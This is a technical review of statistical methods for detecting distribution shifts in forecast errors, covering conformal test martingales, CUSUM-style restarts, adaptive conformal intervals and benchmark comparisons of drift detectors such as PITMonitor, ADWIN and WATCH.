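A forecaster who publishes a full probability distribution can use probability integral transform (PIT) values. An outcome's PIT value is the forecast probability of a value at or below it. Suppose the forecast for demand is a normal distribution with a mean of 17,500 MW and a standard deviation of 304 MW. If actual demand is 18,100 MW, the PIT value is 0.976. Valentin folds PIT values around the middle using |2 × PIT − 1|, which gives 0.952 here, so the outcome falls outside the 95% interval but inside the 96% one. Because each folded value shows which central intervals contain the outcome, checking whether PIT values are uniform checks the coverage of all these intervals at once.

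A disadvantage of the ranking method is that errors from after a change are added to the reference set, so they gradually start to look normal. If a monitor has 100 errors from before a change and 300 from after it, three quarters of its reference set reflects the new conditions. *When Your Model Stops Working* concludes that the monitor must detect the change before the signal fades. Freezing the reference set prevents the fading but brings back the uncertainty about the baseline.

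### Has anything changed, or is the miss rate too high?

Conformal test martingales test the hypothesis that nothing has changed, whereas the bet on misses tests the hypothesis that the miss rate stays at or below a limit. The choice of hypothesis determines which alarms count as false. If a 90% interval has always missed 25% of outcomes, an alarm from a conformal test martingale is false, but an alarm from the bet on misses is correct. If the interval's miss rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reverse holds.

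PIT values can be used to test calibration by betting directly against their uniformity. PITMonitor, the method in *When Your Model Stops Working*, instead ranks each PIT value among earlier ones, so it tests only whether calibration has stayed the same.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should mean that a model has become noticeably worse, because retraining it after every harmless shift takes a lot of resources. Their monitor tracks the model's risk, which here is the miss rate. It calculates an upper confidence bound for the original miss rate and a lower bound for the current one, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound must remain valid under continuous monitoring. If 100 of 1,000 held-out forecasts were misses, the simplest upper bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, is 14.3% with 97.5% confidence. Bounds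 that account for the low variance of rare misses are tighter.

A tolerance can also protect the betting monitor against an unlucky calibration set, but it slows detection. If the operator accepts miss rates up to 15%, a fair bet against an alternative of 30% has a factor of 2 for a miss and 0.82 for a hit, and detecting a 30% miss rate takes about 42 forecasts instead of 20. With 999 calibration errors, the true miss rate is above 12% only about 2% of the time, so a tolerance of 12% may be enough. Detection then takes about 26 forecasts.

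It also matters whether the limit applies to each forecast or to an average. Timans and colleagues require the risk to stay below the limit at every step. For conditions that keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the limit is 15% and the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% after 1,000 forecasts. The average exceeds the limit only after another 333 forecasts, so any earlier alarm from a test of the average would be a false alarm.

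To detect too few misses, a second bettor can use λ = −1, which multiplies wealth by 0.1 after a miss and by 1.1 after a hit. If misses stop completely, this bettor's wealth reaches 20 after 32 forecasts. The operator can average the wealth of the two bettors and keep the alarm threshold at 20, because an average of fair bets is also fair. The two-sided monitor then takes about 24 forecasts instead of 20 to detect a miss rate of 30%.

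### Restarts

A long stable period makes the simple monitor slow to detect a later shift. With a miss rate of 10%, the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.098 per forecast on average. After 100 such forecasts, wealth is typically about 0.00006. If the miss rate then rises to 30%, the bettor needs about 64 forecasts to recover the losses and another 20 to reach the threshold. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the same problem in conformal test martingales and addresses it with two older procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts.

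Both procedures act as if a new bettor joined before every forecast. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, raises an alarm when the richest bettor's wealth reaches the threshold, and Shiryaev–Roberts does so when the bettors' combined wealth reaches it. To run CUSUM, the operator needs to track only one wealth value and reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. New bettors keep bringing in money for as long as either procedure runs, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

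*When Your Model Stops Working* keeps the limit by dividing a single unit of money among all the bettors. The one who starts at forecast k receives 1/(k(k + 1)), so the first receives 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. With the money held for later bettors included, the total is a fair bet that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The operator again needs to track only one number, the current wealth. Before each forecast, the operator adds the new bettor's money to it, and after the outcome, multiplies the sum by the usual factor.

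The table shows approximate detection delays when the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, assuming that misses arrive at exactly their average rates. The first two monitors raise an alarm at a threshold of 20 and have a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%. CUSUM has a threshold of 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

| Stable forecasts before the change | One bettor from the start | Restarts with shared money | CUSUM |
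|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 59 |
| 100 | 84 | 80 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 660 | 110 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 6,400 | 140 | 59 |

Restarts with shared money barely shorten the detection delay when the change comes after 100 stable forecasts, because the bettor who starts just after the change receives only about one ten-thousandth of a unit. When the change comes after 10,000 stable forecasts, restarts cut the delay from 6,400 forecasts to 140.

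### False-alarm probability and average run length

The guarantee in the CUSUM column is for the average run length, the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. It does not limit false alarms over the monitor's lifetime. For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the average run length is at least as large as the threshold. With hourly monitoring, a threshold of 8,760 therefore means that the first false alarm comes after at least a year, on average.

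A threshold of 20 gives different guarantees for different monitors. For a single bettor, it limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm to 5%. For an unweighted restarted monitor, it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 observations. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for loan-risk models that works with monthly data. With monthly data, an unweighted restarted monitor would average at least 20 months to a false alarm, which may be acceptable. With an hourly electricity forecast, the guarantee would be only 20 hours, which would not be.

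A monitor cannot have both a lifetime false-alarm probability below 100% and a finite average run length, which is the expected time to a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that if there is some chance the monitor never raises a false alarm, this expected time is infinite. They recommend controlling the lifetime probability when false alarms have serious consequences, and the average run length when an occasional one is tolerable. For an operator who only has to look at a chart after an alarm, controlling the average run length seems better because detection is faster.

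A long average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm immediately half the time, and after 20,000 hours otherwise, has an average run length of 10,000 hours. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's monitors limit this risk. With a guaranteed average run length of γ, their chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. For hourly observations and γ = 8,760 hours, the chance is at most about 8% in the first 30 days.

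An operator who expects more than one change can also restart CUSUM after every alarm, as *Testing randomness* (2019) describes.

The type of guarantee also affects what an operator can conclude about when a change happened. An alarm shows only that a change probably happened earlier. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, calculate a range of plausible dates by testing every candidate. They reject a date if the data before it or the data after it look like a mixture of old and new conditions. The operator can then recalibrate on the data after the latest plausible date.

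Among alarms that come after a change, the 95% range for the date of the change contains the true date at least 95% of the time. If the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most 5%, the overall guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If only the average run length is bounded, no method can give such an overall guarantee.

### The shortest possible delay

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that older conformal monitors can be very slow to detect a change after a long stable period. In one example, the delay is long even though the bettor uses the exact distribution of the changed data as the betting function. If the stable period is long enough and no false alarm comes first, the delay is almost certain to be at least 9% of that period. A change after 100,000 observations would then take at least about 9,000 more to detect.

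CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can also be slow to detect a change if the betting function doesn't suit it. In one example, the betting function is designed for high p-values, but the change moves the p-values towards the middle of their range. The delay then grows at least in proportion to the square root of the guaranteed average run length γ. Combining several betting functions is not enough to prevent this, because the mixture still carries the gains and losses from before the change.

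Bhattacharyya and Ramdas restart the whole mixture at every possible time of change. They also use recent ranks to learn which ones have become more common. If a change comes after T observations, the delay is then about

- (ln T)/D with a limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability, and
- (ln γ)/D with a guaranteed average run length of γ.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change one new observation provides on average. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, D is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. With T = 10,000, the formula gives a delay of about 60 forecasts. Using the full forecast errors, instead of only whether each observation was a miss, can increase D and so shorten the delay.

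Because the delay grows logarithmically, increasing T or γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lengthens it by only half. A delay proportional to T would become 100 times as long, and one proportional to the square root of γ would become ten times as long.

These formulas describe very long streams and leave out smaller terms that still matter in practice. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas divide the money among the bettors more evenly than in the table above. After 10,000 stable forecasts, their split would reduce the delay for misses from 140 to about 109, still well above 60.

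They also proved that no other monitor with the same guarantee can do better in the long run, if observations are independent and the change comes late. An early change is much harder to detect. If only the first five errors come from the old conditions, the stream looks almost the same as one that followed the new conditions from the start. Waiting doesn't help, because it adds no data from before the change, but a large calibration set from a stable period does, because its errors count as such data.

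The simulations tested a simpler version with a fixed betting function. The data were normally distributed, and their mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations. The restarted monitor detected the change up to about 350 times as fast as the older one, with the largest advantage after the longest stable periods. In 1,000 simulations of 2,000 observations without a change, it raised one false alarm at a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%. The result strongly supports restarts, but the shift was large and the observations were independent, so the advantage may be smaller for forecast errors.

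### Gradual and oscillating shifts

The delay formulas assume one sudden change, but a miss rate can also rise slowly or move up and down. The block-coverage statistic in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* is designed for such cases. For every possible starting point j up to the present time t, it compares the number of misses with the expected number:

Z = |misses from j to t − 0.1 × L| / √L,

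where L = t − j + 1 is the number of forecasts in the block. The monitor reports a shift if Z exceeds a threshold for any starting point. Dividing by √L puts short and long blocks on the same scale, since chance makes Z vary by about 0.3 if misses are independent and their rate is 10%.

In the earlier example, the miss rate alternates between 16% and 4%. If it switches every 400 forecasts, the excesses and shortfalls cancel out over ten full cycles. Another 400 forecasts at 16% then add 24 excess misses. Z is now 0.26 over all 8,400 forecasts, which is less than one standard deviation, but 1.2 over the latest 400, which is four standard deviations.

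The scan also helps with a gradual shift. If the miss rate stays at 10% for 5,000 forecasts and then rises steadily to 20% over the next 1,000, there are 50 excess misses. The excess is 2.2 standard deviations over all 6,000 forecasts but 5.7 over the latest 667. With a single fixed block length, an operator would have to guess the speed of the shift in advance.

When the alarm goes off, the method discards old errors and recalibrates the interval. The paper proves that, for both sudden and gradual shifts, the total gap between actual and nominal coverage grows almost as slowly as any method can achieve. After T forecasts with N sudden changes, the average gap per forecast is roughly proportional to √((N + 1)/T), apart from logarithmic factors.

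The threshold in the proof is far too high for a practical alarm. It is 24√(ln 4τ), where τ is the time at which the current calibration round began, so it is never below 28. A miss rate of 30% would have to last for about 20,000 forecasts before Z reached 28. An operator would need a much lower threshold, which could be set using simulations or their own data from a stable period. The stable period is the better choice if errors persist, because the theory assumes independence, and clustered misses make Z vary much more than 0.3.

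## Theory: changes that misses do not reveal

The detection delays in the previous section were for changes that clearly raise the miss rate. Many changes raise it only slightly, lower it, or leave it unchanged. A monitor that counts misses may take months to detect these changes, or may never detect them.

### Recording only hits and misses

If the interval is the forecast plus or minus 500 MW, an error of 10 MW and one of 490 MW look the same in a record of misses. To see the effect of losing this information, suppose errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the forecast. If the mean error rises by one standard deviation, 26.0% of outcomes fall above the interval and 0.4% below it, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 26.4%.

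Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, proved a limit on how fast any test can detect such a change. A test that is certain to detect it eventually, and whose lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D observations on average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the change is present from the first one. An alarm threshold of 20 corresponds to an α of 5%, and ln 20 is about 3.0. For a record of misses,

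D = 0.264 × ln(0.264/0.1) + 0.736 × ln(0.736/0.9) ≈ 0.108,

so even an ideal test needs about 28 forecasts. For the full errors, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, or 0.5, and an ideal test needs only six.

The gap is much larger for small shifts. If the mean rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, the miss rate rises only to 11.1%. D is then 0.0006 for misses and 0.031 for full errors, so detecting the shift takes about 5,000 forecasts with misses and 96 with full errors. With hourly forecasts, that is seven months instead of four days.

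The miss rate barely changes because misses above the interval become more common (8.2% instead of 5%) while misses below it become rarer (2.9% instead of 5%). An operator who also records the side of each miss can use this difference to recover most of the lost detection speed.

| Change in the errors | Miss rate | Forecasts needed: misses only | Misses and their side | Full errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
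| Mean moves by one standard deviation | 26% | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| Mean moves by a quarter of one | 11% | 5,000 | 220 | 96 |
| Standard deviation grows by half | 27% | 25 | 25 | 14 |
| Standard deviation shrinks by a third | 1.4% | 47 | 47 | 23 |

These figures are for an ideal test whose designer knows the size and direction of the change, so real monitors will be slower in every column.

### Too few misses, and misses that cancel

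A monitor that bets only on excess misses cannot detect a smaller spread. If the standard deviation shrinks by a third, the expected value of the earlier bet on misses falls by 17% with every forecast, and the monitor raises no alarm.

A smaller spread of errors can also hide a second change. Suppose better weather data reduce the standard deviation of the errors from 304 MW to 203 MW, and demand then settles 240 MW below the forecast. The miss rate of the ±500 MW interval is 10% again. A two-sided test of the miss rate would detect neither change, although almost every miss now falls below the interval.

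Changes in miss rates can also cancel between groups. In the example from the first section, the interval misses on 25% of very hot or cold days, which make up a quarter of the year, and on 5% of mild days. If those rates change to 40% and 0%, the overall miss rate is still 10%, but the forecasts are much less reliable on the days when the grid is under most strain. An ideal test that treats the two kinds of day separately would detect this after about 58 days. To run such a test, the operator must choose the right groups in advance and know each group's normal miss rate. If there are many small groups, each has little data.

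The same thing happens over time. Xu and Xie forecast solar power in Atlanta, and their intervals contained between 85% and 90% of outcomes at each of eight hours of the day over the whole test period, but coverage over 30-day windows was much worse near August. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2017) describes a similar pattern at five large US banks. O'Brien and Szerszeń's study, which found banks' loss limits too cautious before and after the 2008 financial crisis, also found that the limits at all five banks were not cautious enough in 2007–2009. A single count of misses over the whole period would have mixed the two failures.

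### Conformal blindness

Conformal p-values rank the errors, so they keep more information than a record of misses. But the ranking still needs a score, a single number that summarises each observation, such as the absolute forecast error in the earlier examples. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) showed that a very large shift can leave the distribution of the scores, and therefore of the p-values, unchanged.

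The example has one input, x, and one outcome, y. Both start with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is 0.5. The best forecast of y is then x/2, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.87. The score is the probability density of y given x, which depends only on the size of the error. The means change after the first 10,000 of 20,000 observations.

In one simulation, the means of x and the outcome move from (0, 0) to (20, 10), so the old and new data form two separate clusters. The forecast x/2 rises by 10, as much as the outcome, and the errors keep their distribution. The p-values therefore stay uniform, so no way of betting on them has an expected profit. In the other simulation, the means move only to (2, 2). The forecast rises by 1 and the outcome by 2, so the errors now average 1, or 1.15 standard deviations. This would raise the miss rate of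 a 90% interval to about 31%. The Simple Jumper, the betting method described in the previous section, ended with wealth above 10²⁵⁵.

The drop in the divergence D when scores replace observations measures how much information is lost. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that this replacement can reduce D but never increase it. For the move to (20, 10), D is 200 for x and y together and zero for the scores. For the move to (2, 2), it is 2.67 for x and y together and about 0.26 for the scores. Most of that loss comes from leaving out the shift in x, and the rest from leaving out the sign of the errors.

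Hallberg Szabadváry also gives the natural reply that the forecasts remain valid after the move to (20, 10). The intervals are no wider than before and still contain the outcome as often as they should, so a forecaster doesn't need an alarm. This seems right for the example, because the relation between x and y is unchanged and coverage is therefore correct at every value of x, much as it was for the operator in the earlier heat wave. Someone who also wants to know whether the process has changed would need a test on the inputs.

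However, the reply does not cover every change that leaves the p-values uniform. Suppose the operator's absolute errors have the same distribution as before, but demand is now always above the forecast. The miss rate is still 10%. An alarm would be useful, because the forecasts are on average 243 MW too low, and an interval from the forecast to 500 MW above it would have the same coverage at half the width.

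Hallberg Szabadváry's *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) has a more extreme example. A classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the score was its confidence in its most likely answer. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in a test stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five letters with the closest confidence to that digit's. The monitor could not distinguish this stream from ordinary digits, although it quickly detected letters chosen without such matching. The reply that predictions remain valid fails here, since no digit is the right label for a letter. The score did not use the true label, so uniform p-values were no evidence that the classifier was right.

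Every fixed score misses some changes. Only the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is after a particular change than before it, loses no information about that change. To calculate it, the operator would have to know in advance what the change will be.

### Intervals that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès used for stock volatility, changes the level of the interval after every outcome:

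αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the level used for forecast t, errₜ is one for a miss and zero for a hit, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005. With a target of 10%, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the level by 0.05 points.

The level can never go far below zero or above one. Below zero, the interval is infinitely wide, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. Above one, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls. Adding up all the updates over T forecasts gives

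misses − αT = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T.

If the level starts at 10%, there can be at most 21 more misses than expected, or 181 fewer, however long the method runs. After 10,000 forecasts, the miss rate is therefore within about 1.8 percentage points of 10%. These limits hold for any data, so no distribution shift can move the long-run miss rate away from its target.

This helps people who use the intervals but makes shifts harder to detect by counting misses. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors grows by half while the calibration set stays the same. A frozen ±500 MW interval would miss 27% of outcomes from then on. The adaptive interval needs to widen to ±750 MW, a level of 1.4%, and about 17 excess misses are enough to widen it that far. After about 200 forecasts, the miss rate is back to about 12%. On average, the earlier bet on misses would add only about 5 to the logarithm of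 its wealth in the first 90 or so forecasts. It would then lose most of that gain, because the miss rate falls below the bet's break-even rate of 17.8%. The CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 8,760 needs a gain of 9.1, so it would usually raise no alarm.

The evidence is now in the adjusted level, which by the formula above is an exact record of accumulated excess misses. The level also moves by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points if outcomes are independent and the calibration set is large. A fall from 10% to 1.4% would therefore be clear evidence of a change.

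*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) applies the same kind of update directly to the half-width, which avoids infinite and empty intervals. With a step size of 50 MW and a target miss rate of 10%, each miss adds 45 MW to the half-width and each hit subtracts 5 MW, so the net change in the half-width is 50 MW times the number of misses in excess of the expected number.

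In a simulation by Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, coverage gave little sign that one model was out of date. The coefficients of a linear relation changed abruptly twice in 2,000 observations. The outdated model came from a method that weighted all past data equally in its regression and adapted only the interval. Its coverage was 89.1%, close to the 90% target, but its intervals were 72% wider than those of a benchmark whose regression gave more weight to recent data. Another method, which needed less computation and also discounted old data in the regression, reached 90.3% coverage with intervals only 1% wider than the benchmark's.

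Changes in interval width can help identify the kind of shift. In the simulations in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), a shift in the mean error widened the intervals suddenly, and they then narrowed as they adapted to the new mean. A larger spread kept them wide for as long as it lasted. When the spread returned to normal, the intervals stayed too wide for a while and had too few misses. Xu and Xie recommend watching width and coverage together. They expect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome to widen the intervals and reduce coverage, whereas a change in the errors alone may affect coverage less.

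Average width can also fail as a signal. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested sets of possible answers to ten-option questions, with a target miss rate of 10%. When the questions shifted towards philosophy, sets with a fixed threshold missed 48.6% of the answers. An adaptive threshold kept the miss rate at 10.7%, but its sets contained 8.89 options on average, compared with 8.84 without the shift. The sets were already too large to grow much. The adaptive threshold had probably moved a lot, because the fixed one admitted only 5.65 options after the shift. The adjusted level or threshold therefore seems safer to monitor than the average width.

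An operator can also keep an unpublished, frozen copy of the interval and count its misses. This takes almost no extra work because the outcomes are available anyway, but the frozen interval's true miss rate is again uncertain.

### New errors in the reference set

The signal in conformal p-values also fades because new errors join the reference set. Suppose the set contains 100 errors when the standard deviation of new errors grows by half. The first new error has a 27% chance of a p-value of 0.1 or less. This chance falls to about 16% once the set includes 100 new errors, 13% with 300 and 11% with 900, so a monitor that has not raised an alarm by then is unlikely to raise one later.

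With 1,000 old errors, the signal takes ten times as long to fade. But a long history also slows monitors that learn how to bet from past p-values, such as the one in *When Your Model Stops Working*. After a long stable period, the new p-values must outweigh many old ones before the bets become profitable, and the signal may fade first.

Better betting cannot fully solve this problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that, for any fixed number of pre-change observations, a monitor that limits its lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5% has barely more than a 5% chance of ever detecting some changes. This applies to all monitors that must work without knowing the old or new distribution, not just those based on ranks.

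### Wider monitoring and its costs

A two-sided test is the easiest improvement to make. The pair of bettors in the previous section would detect a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 1.4% after about 59 forecasts. The block scan in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* is also two-sided. But neither method can detect changes that leave the miss rate at 10%.

Monitoring the whole forecast distribution can reveal many of these changes. Since 2013, US banks have had to report the PIT value of each day's trading result, which shows whether the result would have been a miss at any level, not just at 99%. Gordy and McNeil expect well-designed tests of these values to be more powerful than tests that count misses. But an alarm may concern a part of the distribution that doesn't matter to the user, such as the size of unusually large profits. Gordy and McNeil therefore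 let the user give more weight to some levels than to others. When they tested the forecasts for ten bank portfolios, the results for some portfolios depended materially on these weights.

PIT values can also look correct on average when a model reacts too slowly to volatility, because they are too close to the middle in calm periods and too close to the ends in turbulent ones. Gordy and McNeil check for this by testing whether a value far from the middle tends to follow another one. Differences between groups can cancel in PIT values just as they do in misses, so an operator may still need to monitor hot, cold and mild days separately.

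Another option is to use several scores, for example the signed error, the absolute error and the distance of the inputs from their old average. If each score has its own monitor, multiplying each threshold by the number of monitors keeps the overall false-alarm probability at 5%. With five monitors, the threshold rises from 20 to 100, which lengthens the ideal delay by about 54%. Hallberg Szabadváry also found that a single combined score, which included the distance of x and y from their old means, could detect the move to (20, 10). This score could still miss other changes. Scores that include the inputs bring back the false alarms of input tests, so the operator may get an alarm in every heat wave.

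Someone who knows the prediction interval and can influence the data could keep outcomes inside it while changing them in other ways, so the count of misses would look normal. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that combining scores, each designed to detect a particular harmful change, might give some protection, but has not tested this.

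## Experiments in which the time of the change is known

Enki and colleagues could count false alarms and missed outbreaks because they had added the outbreaks to the data themselves. Researchers test monitors of forecasting models the same way, by introducing a change at a chosen moment in simulated or rearranged data. Any alarm before the change is false, and the detection delay is the number of observations from the change to the first alarm after it. Researchers repeat the experiment many times to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of changes detected and the average delay.

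### Eight detectors on a synthetic stream

*When Your Model Stops Working* compared its method, PITMonitor, with seven detectors from river, a software library for data streams. PITMonitor ranks each PIT value among the earlier ones and bets on the resulting p-values, with the restarts and shared money described earlier. It learns how to bet by sorting past p-values into 100 bins. Each bin starts with a count of one, and a new p-value multiplies wealth by 100 times its bin's share of the total count. For example, after 900 p-values, a bin that contains 20 of them has a count of 21 out of 1,000. If the next p-value falls in that bin, it multiplies wealth by 2.1.

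The forecaster was a neural network trained on 10,000 observations from FriedmanDrift, a synthetic regression stream, to forecast a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome. It explained 96% of the variance in new data and was well calibrated. The detectors then monitored it in 10,000 trials, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after.

The experiments used three kinds of change. A sudden change affected all inputs at once. A gradual change had a transition of 500 observations, each equally likely to come from the old or the new conditions. A local change began in part of the input range and expanded in abrupt steps. The table gives the share of trials in which each detector found the change, followed by the detector's mean delay.

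| Detector | Trials with a false alarm | Sudden change | Gradual change | Local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM-A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| HDDM-W | 90.5% | 9.4%, 15 | 9.4%, 46 | 9.4%, 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7%, 344 | 8.7%, 562 | 1.6%, 1,759 |
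| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

EDDM and the two HDDM methods are relatives of DDM, and KSWIN applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a sliding window.

Each detector stopped at its first alarm, so a trial with a false alarm could not count as a detection. For PITMonitor and ADWIN, the detection and false-alarm percentages add up to 100%, so both found the change in every trial that had not already ended in a false alarm. The difference between 96.2% and 99.1% therefore reflects only false alarms. DDM and HDDM-A did miss changes, and when the change was local, DDM raised no alarm in 69% of trials and HDDM-A raised none in 42%.

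ADWIN was better than PITMonitor on every measure in this benchmark. PITMonitor's delays were longer partly because of its lifetime limit on false alarms. The bettor who starts just after the change, at observation 2,501, receives only about one six-millionth of a unit and must multiply it by 125 million to reach the alarm threshold of 20. PITMonitor's bets also adapt slowly after a long stable period, as described earlier, because 50 new p-values make up less than 2% of the counts in its bins.

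The local change was hardest for PITMonitor because the early steps barely altered the overall distribution of PIT values. ADWIN usually raised its alarm soon after the first step.

PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened. It measures how strongly the p-values since each possible date depart from uniformity and picks the date with the strongest evidence. The average error was 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, so an operator would know which data to use for recalibration. For local changes, the error was 1,839 observations, because the method tends to find the largest step rather than the first.

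### Default settings and stable data

The four detectors that raised false alarms in about 90% of the benchmark's trials or more all ran with the library's default settings, so they may still be useful when tuned. The right threshold for the Page-Hinkley test, for example, depends on the size of the errors. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, tuned the same test on 20 stable series in a simulation of wireless interference. They also applied it to averages of 100 observations, because it raised about ten times too many alarms on single ones. With these changes, it raised no more false alarms than their own detector, and their forecasting method worked about equally well with either detector.

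DDM and its three relatives were also at a disadvantage because they accept only right-or-wrong outcomes, so the benchmark counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded the median error in the training data. This amounts to recording the misses of a 50% interval, which are less informative than those of a 90% interval for some changes. If the standard deviation of normally distributed errors grows by half, an ideal test needs about 63 forecasts with a 50% interval but 25 with a 90% interval.

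ADWIN's false-alarm rate of 0.9% applies to 2,500 observations, and ADWIN does not limit the chance of a false alarm over its lifetime. If false alarms continued at the same pace, the chance of at least one would pass 5% after about 14,000 observations, or 19 months of hourly forecasts, and reach 30% after 100,000. PITMonitor's lifetime chance stays below 5% as long as its assumptions hold. ADWIN still looks like the better choice for a forecasting model that will be replaced within a year.

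The benchmark satisfied PITMonitor's assumptions by design, since the observations before the change were independent draws from one distribution. Forecast errors that persist from hour to hour or vary with the seasons could cause many more false alarms. PITMonitor may also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so an operator should check a histogram of PIT values after the alarm. A flat histogram indicates good calibration, and peaks at both ends indicate intervals that are too narrow.

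### Tolerating harmless changes in the inputs

A monitor that ranks forecast errors can raise an alarm when difficult days become more common, even if the forecasts are as good as before on each kind of day. WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, tries to avoid such alarms by reweighting past errors. Each error's weight is proportional to how common its inputs are now, divided by how common they were before.

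In the first section's example, very hot or cold days went from a quarter of all days to half. Errors from those days would get a weight of 2, and errors from mild days a weight of two-thirds. Errors above 500 MW occur on 25% of very hot or cold days and 5% of mild days, so the weights raise the p-value of a 500 MW error from 0.10 to 0.15. Errors above 500 MW now also occur on 15% of all days, so the p-values remain uniform and a bettor cannot expect to profit. The 90% interval widens, and its miss rate stays at 10%.

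WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It starts to reweight when a second monitor detects a change in the inputs. This monitor's bets depend only on the inputs, each scored by its distance from similar past inputs. If the new inputs are too different from the old ones, reweighting fails and the main monitor raises an alarm. The results of the two monitors together suggest a cause for the alarm.

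| Monitor of inputs | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, no need to retrain |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too large for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

WATCH's diagnosis can be wrong if the inputs and their relation to the outcome change at the same time. In a case like the French lockdown, where recent demand was one of the inputs, both monitors might raise an alarm, and WATCH would report only a change in the inputs.

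Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data about medical spending, bike rentals and superconducting materials. To create a harmless covariate shift, they drew later observations mainly from certain parts of the data. In the medical data, the change came after 500 of 3,000 test observations. The coverage of ordinary 90% intervals rose, yet an ordinary conformal test martingale raised an alarm. On average over 200 runs, WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage at its target and raised no alarm.

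They also brightened photographs for an image classifier. When they left more than half the images unaltered and brightened the rest slightly, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. When they left 30% unaltered and applied the strongest brightening to the rest, WATCH raised one too. This is the desired behaviour, but the image results are averages over only five runs.

### An assumption missing from the theory

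The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed a lifetime limit on false alarms under conditions that were too broad. Using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory for the fifth version led the researchers to find the gap. The proof needs an extra assumption, which they call bag sufficiency: the next observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order.

Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third equals the second if the first two differ, and is another fair coin toss if they match. Even with the right weights, the second p-value helps to predict the third. When the second p-value is below ½, the third averages 5/12 instead of ½, and a bettor who knows this can expect to gain 8.3% on the third bet. Wealth can therefore grow even though the hypothesis under test is true, so the false-alarm limit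 fails.

Prinster and colleagues say that their experiments are unaffected because the observations are independent in the kind of shift they test. But order matters in many time series. Today's electricity demand, for example, depends more on yesterday's than on last month's, so the limit may not hold for such series.

The practical version has another gap because WATCH stops adding new errors to the calibration set once it starts to reweight. All later p-values depend on the same finite set, so they are no longer independent. The limit then holds only if that set is large enough to represent the true distribution of errors, much as in the earlier problem of the uncertain baseline.

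### Misses compared with other signals

Prinster and colleagues also introduced harmful concept shifts 100 observations after deployment and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitors of the miss rate. The table shows the average delays when both methods used weighted intervals. One pair of monitors limited the lifetime false-alarm probability to 1%, and the other had an average run length of 20,000.

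| Data | WATCH, lifetime limit | Miss rate, lifetime limit | WATCH, average run length | Miss rate, average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

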